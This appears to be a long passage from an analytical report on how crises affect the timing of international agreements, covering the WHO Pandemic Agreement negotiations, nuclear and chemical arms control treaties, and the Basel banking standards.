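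Sessions in July and September ended without agreement. The ninth session, from 2 to 13 November, also ended without one, although its Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March so that the Assembly can decide in May 2027.

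As of December 2026, the agreement has none of the 60 ratifications it needs. Governments have adopted it but not signed it, although NPR's headline describes it as signed. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an inquiry into the pandemic response, estimated in May that it could take effect in two to three years (Free Malaysia Today, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*, 2026). The tobacco treaty needed 40 ratifications and took effect 21 months after adoption. At the same pace, a Pandemic Agreement completed in May 2027 would take effect around February 2029, nine years after WHO declared the emergency.

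### What weakened between drafts

The "zero draft" that WHO (2023) put before negotiators contained several commitments that the adopted text weakened or dropped.

| Subject | Draft of February 2023 | Adopted text of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies for WHO in a pandemic | 20% of the production of vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment, half of it donated | "Rapid access targeting 20%" of participating manufacturers' vaccines, treatments and tests |
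| Patents and other intellectual property | States support temporary waivers during a pandemic | No commitment to waivers |
| Prices | States require manufacturers with public funding to disclose prices and contract terms | States adopt policies on publicly funded research, which "may include" affordable pricing |
| Injuries from pandemic vaccines | States set up a global compensation mechanism | WHO prepares non-binding advice on managing legal risks |

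The supply commitment changed least. The draft had presented the 20 percent as one of several options for users of the data, while the final agreement sets it as a target for every participating manufacturer. Manufacturers would still donate 10 percent and sell another 10 percent at affordable prices, according to BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* counts a fixed share of production among developing countries' main demands. But the target has no practical effect until the annex determines who has to participate.

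The other three commitments became much weaker, though some of the soft wording was there from the start. The BBC points out that the final agreement provides for technology transfer only when it is "mutually agreed", but the zero draft had already called for transfers "on mutually agreed terms".

Richer countries also failed to get some of what they wanted. GHTC's *Pandemic Agreement Briefer* (2025) says that the United States and the European Union wanted ambitious duties to monitor diseases, and that African countries resisted because of the cost. The adopted text makes national surveillance plans "subject to the availability of resources", so a poor country can do less without breaking the treaty.

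### Fading urgency and other causes

The zero draft was a proposal from the officials leading the talks, and its cover note made clear that it did not commit any delegation. So although the text became weaker as the pandemic receded, these changes don't show that fading alarm led governments to abandon clauses they had accepted.

The same disputes existed when alarm was high. In October 2020, with COVID-19 killing thousands of people every day, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on pandemic products. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed the request. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but in June 2022 trade ministers agreed on a much narrower exception. European governments that refused a broad waiver at the height of the pandemic would probably have refused it in 2025 too,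 even if the urgency had lasted.

The argument over samples goes back further, to at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu viruses because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. WHO's members took until 2011 to agree on a framework for pandemic influenza, which uses binding contracts with manufacturers but isn't a treaty. Negotiators on the annex want something similar for many more pathogens, including ones nobody has discovered.

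The American withdrawal came too late to explain the missed 2024 deadline. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and stop negotiating on the agreement, and the other governments adopted it four months later. The withdrawal may have hurt the annex more than the agreement itself. NPR reports that the United States is signing deals with individual countries to exchange health aid for pathogen data. Each deal gives a poorer country something sooner than the annex could, and leaves fewer countries that would withhold data to get better terms.

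The United States has also opposed softer statements of support. In September 2026, it blocked consensus on a UN declaration about pandemics. The General Assembly passed the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with only Argentina and Israel joining the United States against it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

The dispute over where the virus came from probably had a smaller, indirect effect. On the day in March 2021 when leaders called for a treaty, WHO published a joint study with Chinese scientists that called a laboratory leak extremely unlikely. WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the question needed more investigation, and in July China rejected WHO's plan for further work. Neither China nor the United States had signed the leaders' call. Trump's order to leave WHO cited its handling of a pandemic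 that began in Wuhan. But the clauses that held up the agreement and its annex were about technology, money and contracts, not about investigating outbreaks.

Fading urgency may still have removed the pressure to settle. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO* that some delegations saw no reason to rush by the September 2026 session. Waiting can make sense for countries that want binding contracts, because they have the most leverage before they sign. At the May Assembly, South Africa warned that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex".

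Long talks can also lose momentum for reasons that have little to do with public alarm. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the treaty talks, worries in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that the process will lose the diplomats and health experts who were there from the beginning. Their successors would have to learn which compromises had already failed and why. Amprou returned in November 2026 to co-chair the talks on the annex.

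Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in mid-2026, but the July and September sessions still ended without agreement. This suggests that fading urgency wasn't the main problem, though the evidence is weak because a regional outbreak doesn't threaten most governments as COVID-19 did. Overall, the dispute between richer and poorer countries explains most of the delay, and the loss of urgency explains why governments could leave that dispute unresolved.

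### Panic and neglect

Governments usually spend heavily during an outbreak and cut back once it ends, a pattern public health officials call "panic and neglect". The preamble of the zero draft included a promise to break this cycle. The adopted preamble keeps a general appeal for political commitment and resources but omits the phrase.

American spending after Ebola follows the pattern on a small scale. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had a regular budget of roughly $60 million a year to detect and contain outbreaks abroad. In December 2014 Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funds for Ebola. The CDC received about $600 million of this to strengthen other countries' defences over five years, tripling this budget to about $180 million a year.

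In April 2016 the White House moved $510 million of unspent Ebola funds to the response to Zika, another epidemic virus. In February 2018 The Washington Post reported that the CDC was preparing to scale back its work in 39 of 49 countries as its share of the Ebola money ran out. Congress then added about $50 million a year to the regular budget. Spending therefore rose from roughly $60 million a year to $180 million, then fell to $110 million, so neglect undid only part of the increase.

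The swing after COVID-19 was much larger. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington estimates that health aid to poorer countries was between $40 billion and $45 billion in 2019, about $80 billion in 2021 and about $50 billion in 2024. The amount above the 2019 level thus halved every 13 to 18 months on average. Total health aid then fell to about $39 billion in 2025, mainly because the United States cut foreign aid in general, for reasons that had little to do with fading concern about the pandemic.

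Health aid figures overstate the neglect, because donors had no reason to keep buying COVID-19 vaccines at the 2021 rate. Preparedness funding is a better measure. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. Donors launched a Pandemic Fund that September and initially pledged about $2 billion in total, about a fifth of one year's estimated gap. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft of the declaration that passed in October, acknowledges that the world is "still insufficiently prepared".

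### Institutions that outlast attention

The same history supports a more hopeful reading. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement two years after WHO had ended the emergency, when newspapers and most voters had turned to other issues. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly* calls the adoption a victory in an "unforgiving geopolitical context". At the same Assembly, members also agreed to pay WHO higher dues.

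The talks continued mostly because of routine. The Assembly meets every May, so after each failure negotiators had a new deadline and had to face ministers. The officials leading the talks could propose compromises that no government wanted to suggest first. Governments had also said publicly that they would produce a treaty, and none wanted to be blamed for ending the process. The 1995 mandate to revise the Health Regulations had stayed in place in the same way until SARS made the work more urgent.

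The negotiators persisted until the treaty was adopted, but they got there by postponing the clause that would cost the most. Governments cannot sign the treaty yet, so it does not yet protect anyone. Amprou defends the compromise, arguing that a less ambitious text is better than nothing and that governments can build on it later. Clark says that "the longer it drags on, the harder it gets."

The decision due in May 2027 will help show which of them is right. If governments accept contracts that bind companies before they use the data, a standing institution will have secured a major concession more than seven years after the shock. Voluntary terms would be a weaker result, because manufacturers could again decide during a pandemic how much to share.

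## Timing the arms control negotiations

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the usual example of a crisis leading to arms control. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* credits the crisis with "the first impetus to pursue true nuclear arms control". But governments had been discussing a test ban since 1955, and the Soviet Union had turned down almost the same treaty less than two months before the crisis.

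### From fallout to a failed moratorium

In the Castle Bravo test at the end of February 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with the force of 15 megatons of TNT, nearly twice what the testers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of its crew. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces a military analysis from that May, which found that such a bomb could make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. Even so, the three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

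The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in May 1955 as part of a plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, regard the proposals of those years as propaganda. President Eisenhower was interested in a halt to testing, partly because he thought the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to continue.

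Serious talks began in 1958 without any new accident. On 31 March, the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped testing, putting the United States under pressure to respond. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. Negotiations between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened on 31 October, and none of the three tested again for nearly three years.

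The talks stalled over how to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. New American data suggested that this was much harder than the scientists had thought. The data overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for years. By the spring of 1960, negotiators had nevertheless agreed on the outline of a ban on all but small underground tests. They left it to a summit in Paris that May to settle how many inspections to allow each year and how long to suspend the small tests. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of agreement at the summit disappeared.

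The U-2 incident is a reminder that a sudden crisis can also destroy an agreement, which a count of completed treaties can't show.

The moratorium collapsed during another crisis, over the status of Berlin. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again. Over the next three months it exploded 31 bombs, one of them the largest in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Within days of the announcement, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would need no inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. The United States resumed its own tests, and the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 in 1962.

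### What the missile crisis added

On 27 August 1962, the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties in Geneva. One banned all tests and required inspections. The other banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy and Macmillan (1962) said in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing* that governments could verify this partial ban without visiting one another's territory. A United Nations record of the next day's meeting shows the American delegate offering to sign either treaty. According to The Press' *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals* (1962), the Soviet delegate had already rejected both and attacked the partial ban as an attempt to legalise underground testing.

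The treaty that the three powers signed a year later was very close to the second draft, so how quickly it was negotiated depends heavily on the starting date one chooses.

| Starting point | Completed months to signature on 5 August 1963 |
|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, February 1954 | 113 |
| First Soviet proposal, May 1955 | 98 |
| Start of the Geneva negotiations, October 1958 | 57 |
| Western draft of a partial ban, August 1962 | 11 |
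| End of the missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | 9 |
| Khrushchev's acceptance of a partial ban, 2 July 1963 | 1 |

The West had made its offer before the crisis, so the question is why Khrushchev accepted it. He did move soon after the crisis, but towards a different treaty, a ban on every kind of test. On 19 December 1962 he told Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections, and the Soviet side then offered two or three a year. The Americans had treated eight to ten as the minimum, though Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. At their closest, the two leaders were only a few inspections a year apart, although they also disagreed about how inspectors would work.

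By July 1963, Khrushchev refused to accept any inspections. He compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. This reversal could be a sign of fading urgency, but Khrushchev also felt deceived. He believed that an American negotiator had led the Soviet side to expect that three inspections would be enough, and Washington then asked for more.

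Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the crisis. On 10 June, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington, which the Soviet government broadcast in full. Around the same time, Khrushchev's quarrel with China was becoming an open break. On 2 July he announced in East Berlin that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. American officials gave the idea much more serious attention only after that, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*. Talks in Moscow began on 15 July and lasted ten days. Chinese envoys led by Deng Xiaoping were in the city for separate talks with the Soviets, which went badly. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China.

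China's nuclear ambitions were also a central consideration in Kennedy's pursuit of a test ban, according to Burr and Montford. In March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

Another explanation for the treaty is public concern about fallout. The Nuclear Museum quotes a textbook that calls the treaty "a direct response to growing public and scientific concern" about testing. This concern explains why the partial ban covered the tests that spread radioactive dust, and why governments had been talking since the 1950s. It explains the 1963 timing less well, because Americans favoured resuming tests by two to one in a July 1961 Gallup poll.

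The crisis probably brought the treaty forward by making both leaders want a visible success, but the break with China had more effect on the exact month. The two causes are hard to separate because the crisis also worsened the quarrel with China, whose leaders accused Khrushchev of surrendering over Cuba. The treaty can reasonably stay in the "near miss" row of the count, but it is weak evidence that arms control needs a crisis.

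The hotline is a better example of a direct effect than the test ban, which would not have prevented the crisis or ended it sooner. During the crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced his final decision over the radio to save time. On 20 June 1963, less than eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. It was cheap, required no inspectors and fixed a problem that the crisis had exposed.

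### What the negotiators left out

To reach agreement in Moscow, the Soviets gave up their request for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, and the Americans dropped an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions. The treaty's largest omission was underground testing. Kennedy also needed support at home, so he promised the military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests and the weapons laboratories more money. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963, only two months after the signing.

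Ending the visible tests was the easy part, and Kimball and Boese argue that it weakened public pressure for a complete ban. The pandemic negotiators have tried to avoid a similar loss of pressure by delaying signature until their annex is ready.

The complete ban took another 33 years. The superpowers agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but talks on a full ban from 1977 to 1980 failed. Negotiations reopened in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and the main testing powers except China had suspended their programmes. In 1995, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to finish the talks by 1996 as part of a bargain to extend that treaty indefinitely. India blocked consensus in Geneva in August 1996, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

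The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. It needs ratification by all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors, so any one of them can block it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China has signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still had some influence. In the 25 years after India's and Pakistan's tests of 1998, only North Korea carried out a nuclear explosion.

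### Cost, fear and a change of policy

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how quickly rivals can agree when the alternative is expensive. In 1921, three years after the First World War ended, Britain, the United States and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford, and the concern was the cost of the next arms race. The conference opened on 12 November 1921 with an American offer to scrap ships, and five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, less than three months later. It limited their total battleship tonnage and stopped most new construction for ten years. The treaty isn't in the count of 25 because only those five powers could join.

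Compliance with the naval limits was easy to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote the British navy's view that it would soon hear "from one source or another" if a rival started a battleship. The powers that agreed to these limits could not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and others could not easily tell. The naval limits restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s, when Japan abandoned them.

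The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came mainly from fear that nuclear weapons would spread. It lets five states keep theirs for the time being and forbids all other members to acquire them. The count treats China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, as the trigger, but the UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961 at Ireland's request. After the test, the superpowers still argued about West Germany. The United States wanted a shared NATO nuclear fleet, and the Soviet Union feared that this would give Germans access to nuclear weapons. The two governments could present identical drafts in August 1967 because Washington had given up the fleet. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. On this view, other countries' growing power worried them more than any single event.

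The bombing of Hiroshima, a much greater shock, had failed to produce such a treaty twenty years earlier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies of the years after the bombing, when governments seriously discussed giving an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The American version, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The bombing had started the discussion, but it could not give a country without the bomb a reason to let its rival keep one. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the group of nuclear states small.

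A change in US policy was the decisive step toward the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain proposed a separate ban on germ weapons in 1968. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced them before any treaty required it. His advisers considered them unreliable in war and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. States signed the convention on 10 April 1972, 28 months after Nixon's announcement.

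One possible trigger for the Biological Weapons Convention was a scandal over nerve gas, a chemical weapon that the convention doesn't ban. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, probably from the gas, and the scandal was one reason for the review that led to Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons.

Countries agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention quickly, partly because it has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992. Members later spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

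### Chemical weapons, from the trenches to Ghouta

Poison gas killed around 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. In response, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but it let countries keep making and storing it, and many reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

Negotiators in Geneva began formal work on a complete ban on chemical weapons in 1980. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas, killing up to 5,000 people, most of them civilians. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war without singling out Iraq. In January 1989, 149 governments met in Paris and called for a convention as soon as possible. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 13 January 1993, nearly five years after Halabja.

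The Soviet Union made one of the hardest concessions in August 1987, before the Halabja attack, when it accepted the principle that inspectors could visit any suspected site at short notice, without a right of refusal. The United States made another in May 1991, when it stopped insisting on keeping a small stockpile of chemical weapons until every country capable of making them had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Halabja made a ban more urgent and reminded governments that the 1925 rules had failed, but the end of the Cold War did more to make inspections and disarmament acceptable. The convention entered into force in April 1997 and created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

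That body made a very fast response possible in Syria. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 according to the American government. The rest happened within weeks:

- 14 September: Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria submitted its papers to join the convention.
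- 27 September: the OPCW set a timetable, and the Security Council made it binding.
- 1 October: the first inspectors arrived in Damascus.
- 14 October: the convention took effect for Syria, 54 days after the attack.

By June 2014, ships had taken the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of Syria. Nobody could have written a convention, trained inspectors and agreed on methods of destruction in 54 days.

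The existing treaty explains how quickly Syria joined, but not why. President Obama was threatening air strikes, and Russia, Syria's protector, wanted to prevent them. Gas attacks had killed Syrians earlier in 2013 without persuading the government to join. The attacks also continued after Syria became a member. It hid part of its chemical stockpile, and international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. An institution that is ready before a crisis can turn a few weeks of pressure into a legal obligation, but it cannot ensure that the state complies.

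### Buying speed with narrower membership

Supporters of a ban on landmines moved faster by leaving out the governments that opposed it. In May 1996, states had tightened the rules on mines under the 1980 conventional weapons convention, but they did not ban them, because decisions there require consensus and the large military powers wanted to keep their mines.

That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to return within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. The negotiations were open to states that already accepted this goal, and a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a long delay before some of its duties took effect. The other states refused, and the United States withdrew. In December 1997, 122 states signed in Ottawa.

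No single disaster started the process. Mines had been killing and maiming people for decades, and a coalition of charities had campaigned for a ban since 1992. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had drawn press coverage to Angola's minefields that January, died the day before the final negotiating conference opened. Her death increased public attention, but the core of the draft and the deadline were already in place.

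The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Mines are useful mainly to armies that expect a land invasion, so states that did not expect one gave up the least by joining. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Narrow membership can still be useful if a weapon harms people wherever it is used, but it is much less useful when the danger comes mainly from the states that stay outside.

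### Why inspections limit what a crisis can do

Coe and Vaynman ask why states rarely agree to stop an arms race, even though it costs both sides money and both would be better off stopping. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. They argue that states resist such inspections because the inspectors would also see things that help an enemy, such as weak defences or the location of targets. An agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain by attacking or building up its own forces.

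In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the watched state keeps its promise if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other party detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two parties together save by having an agreement, G is what the cheater gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheater can expect to lose when the other party finds out, and the right side is the expected gain.

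With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 40 for G, 1 for k and 5 for S, the right side is 3 and the chance of detection must be at least 56 percent. If the saving, S, doubles to 10, 22 percent is enough. Coe and Vaynman don't discuss crises, but this suggests one way a crisis could help. A government that has just come close to war may expect an unrestrained arms race to cost more, which would raise S and allow the agreement to work with weaker monitoring.

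A crisis doesn't relax the second condition for an agreement, which is that the detection rate must stay below the level at which inspections would reveal too much. If the minimum rate needed to catch cheating is 56 percent and the maximum safe rate is 40 percent, no agreement is possible. A crisis that lowered the minimum to 22 percent would make one possible, but a drop to only 45 percent would not. A crisis can even make agreement harder by convincing a government that its rival is about to attack, so that it wants to hide more. A crisis should therefore help most where spies, satellites or air samplers can already provide nearly all the detection needed.

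The test ban fits this prediction well. Outsiders could detect atmospheric tests because fallout drifts across borders, and the three powers agreed to ban them. Verifying a ban on underground tests would have required inspectors. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", as Burr and Montford record.

| Agreement | How other members could check compliance | Risk of exposing secrets |
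|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Spies and newspapers | Very low |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Each side's own instruments | Very low |
| SALT I limits on missiles, 1972 | Satellites | Low |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No reliable method | None, as there are no inspections |
| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Inspections at agreed sites | Reduced by the choice of sites and equipment |
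| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | International inspectorate | Reduced by limits on what inspectors see |

Technology changed the outcome in two of these cases. A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved. In the INF talks, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept such inspections at its own plants. The final treaty gave each side access to one missile factory. A sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A crisis could not have produced the satellites or the sensor in a few months.

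The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder case for the model. No one could check compliance reliably, so the model predicts either no agreement or one that covers a weapon with little value. American leaders did see little value in germ weapons. Soviet leaders saw more, but signed anyway because cheating was easy. The model is better at explaining when an agreement can hold than when governments will sign one.

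Coe and Vaynman test their argument on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are important, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. In 1963, for example, Kennedy had to satisfy military chiefs who feared Soviet cheating but also wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons for its own sake. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy because the other side refuses strong inspections. That may be true of some senators, but it doesn't explain the resistance of generals who wanted new weapons.

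### How long an agreement lasts

New START expired even though it had solved the inspection problem. The United States and Russia signed it on 8 April 2010, after about a year of talks and no nuclear emergency. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear weapons and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It could be extended once, by up to five years, and the two governments agreed to do so in 2021, just before the treaty was due to end.

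Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Relations between the United States and Russia became much worse after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to Drozdenko (2026) in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 partly to discourage American aid to Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits. The war raised fears of nuclear use to their highest level in decades, but it led to no new restraints and weakened existing ones.

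In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea. He later turned the offer down. When the treaty ended on 5 February 2026, the two largest nuclear arsenals were without treaty limits for the first time in more than half a century. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty, and the administration wanted China to take part.

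When an agreement has an expiry date, governments must renew it if they want to keep it, whether or not anyone is alarmed at the time. The 1963 test ban has no end date and is still in force. But an unlimited term offers only partial protection, since states can usually withdraw. The United States left the INF Treaty, which also had no end date, in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says the three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since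 2010 without tangible results. Russia said in February that it would respect the old limits as long as it saw the United States doing the same, but neither country is legally bound to do so.

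## Timing the financial regulation negotiations

Global bank rules don't legally bind any country either, yet almost every country with large international banks applies some version of them. The best known are the Basel accords, three sets of standards on how much of its own money a bank needs to absorb losses. A group of central banks and regulators called the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes them. KNF's *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial regulator, explains that the Committee relies on each country's authorities to write its standards into national law.

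### What soft law does to speed and durability

Soft law speeds up the first half of the process. Once the Committee agrees, nobody has to sign or ratify anything, and many regulators can apply the standard under powers they already have. In the United States, three agencies can adopt a Basel standard after a public consultation, without a vote in Congress, but the European Union has to pass legislation. The delay therefore comes during national rule-making, rather than at ratification as it would with a treaty, and each country starts on its own date.

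The effect on durability is mixed. Members of the Committee promise in its charter to implement the standards fully for their international banks, according to *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. No court can enforce the promise. Since 2012 members have reviewed one another's rules and published the results, but a bad review has few consequences. In December 2014 reviewers gave the EU the second-lowest of four grades, partly because it had exempted some derivatives, and the EU kept the exemption.

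A government that wants weaker rules can postpone a standard or leave part of it out and still remain a member in good standing. But the Committee can improve a standard without waiting for governments to ratify the change, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up a phase-out.

### From Herstatt to Basel III

Three financial crises led to new institutions or standards, at very different speeds.

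| Crisis | Response | Date | Months since the crisis began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herstatt failure, June 1974 | Governors create the Basel Committee | December 1974 | 5 |
| Debt crisis, August 1982 | Committee publishes a draft capital standard | December 1987 | About 64 |
| | Governors approve Basel I | July 1988 | About 71 |
| Lehman Brothers failure, September 2008 | G20 leaders meet in Washington | November 2008 | 2 |
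| | G20 leaders create the Financial Stability Board | April 2009 | 6 |
| | Committee publishes Basel III | December 2010 | 27 |
| | Committee completes Basel III | December 2017 | 110 |

On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day, but they never received the dollars they were owed in New York, where it was still morning. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, already met regularly in Basel, and in December they set up the Basel Committee. Goodhart, an economist who wrote a history of the Committee's early years, finds that the governors were thinking mainly of Herstatt and the turmoil it had caused in currency markets.

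Creating the Basel Committee required no country to change its rules. The committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for supervising banks' foreign branches between the home country and the host. The Concordat didn't remove the risk that had hurt Herstatt's trading partners, which was paying out one currency before receiving the other. Large banks didn't start a shared system that settles both payments together until 2002, 28 years after Herstatt failed.

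The second crisis began in August 1982, when Mexico told the American government it could not repay its foreign debts. Other Latin American countries soon had the same problem, and the largest American banks had lent the region more than their entire capital. In 1983 Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund more money, but in return it told regulators to set minimum capital levels and to seek similar rules abroad. Talks in the Committee then made little progress for several years, because countries defined capital differently and higher requirements would have forced weak banks to raise money when investors least wanted to provide it.

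American and British regulators broke the deadlock in January 1987 by announcing a common standard of their own. Foreign banks had reason to fear that they would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. The Committee published its draft that December, and the governors approved it seven months later. Basel I required:

capital ≥ 8% × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + ...)

Each A is the amount a bank has lent to one type of borrower, and each w is the risk weight for that type. The weight was 100 percent for loans to companies and 50 percent for home mortgages, so a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 lent to a company and $4 for every $100 of mortgages. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

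Political scientists disagree about how much the debt crisis contributed to Basel I. Oatley and Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted to protect their banks from the cost of tighter domestic rules by imposing the same cost on foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones. If they are right, the crisis created the demand in Washington for higher capital requirements, but pressure on other countries' banks produced the international agreement.

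National leaders began the response to the third crisis. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Two months later, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies whose finance ministers had met since 1999, held their first summit, in Washington, and agreed on a list of reforms with deadlines. In April 2009 they turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks and coordinates reforms. Like the Basel Committee, the FSB cannot bind its members.

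The Committee tightened some rules in July 2009. In September 2010 its governing body announced new minimum capital levels, and the full text of Basel III followed in December. Basel III raised the minimum for common equity (the money shareholders have put in or left in the bank) from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 7 percent, including a buffer. It also required banks to hold enough cash or easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. Banks had until 2019 to meet the full requirements.

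Basel II gives a rough idea of the pace without a crisis. The Basel Committee proposed it in June 1999 and published it in June 2004, after what BIS describes as almost six years of intensive preparation. Basel III took 27 months from the Lehman failure to its first version in 2010, but the Committee was revising an existing text and left the hardest technical questions for later. The final package came in 2017, more than nine years after Lehman failed.

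### Why 2008 moved faster than 1982

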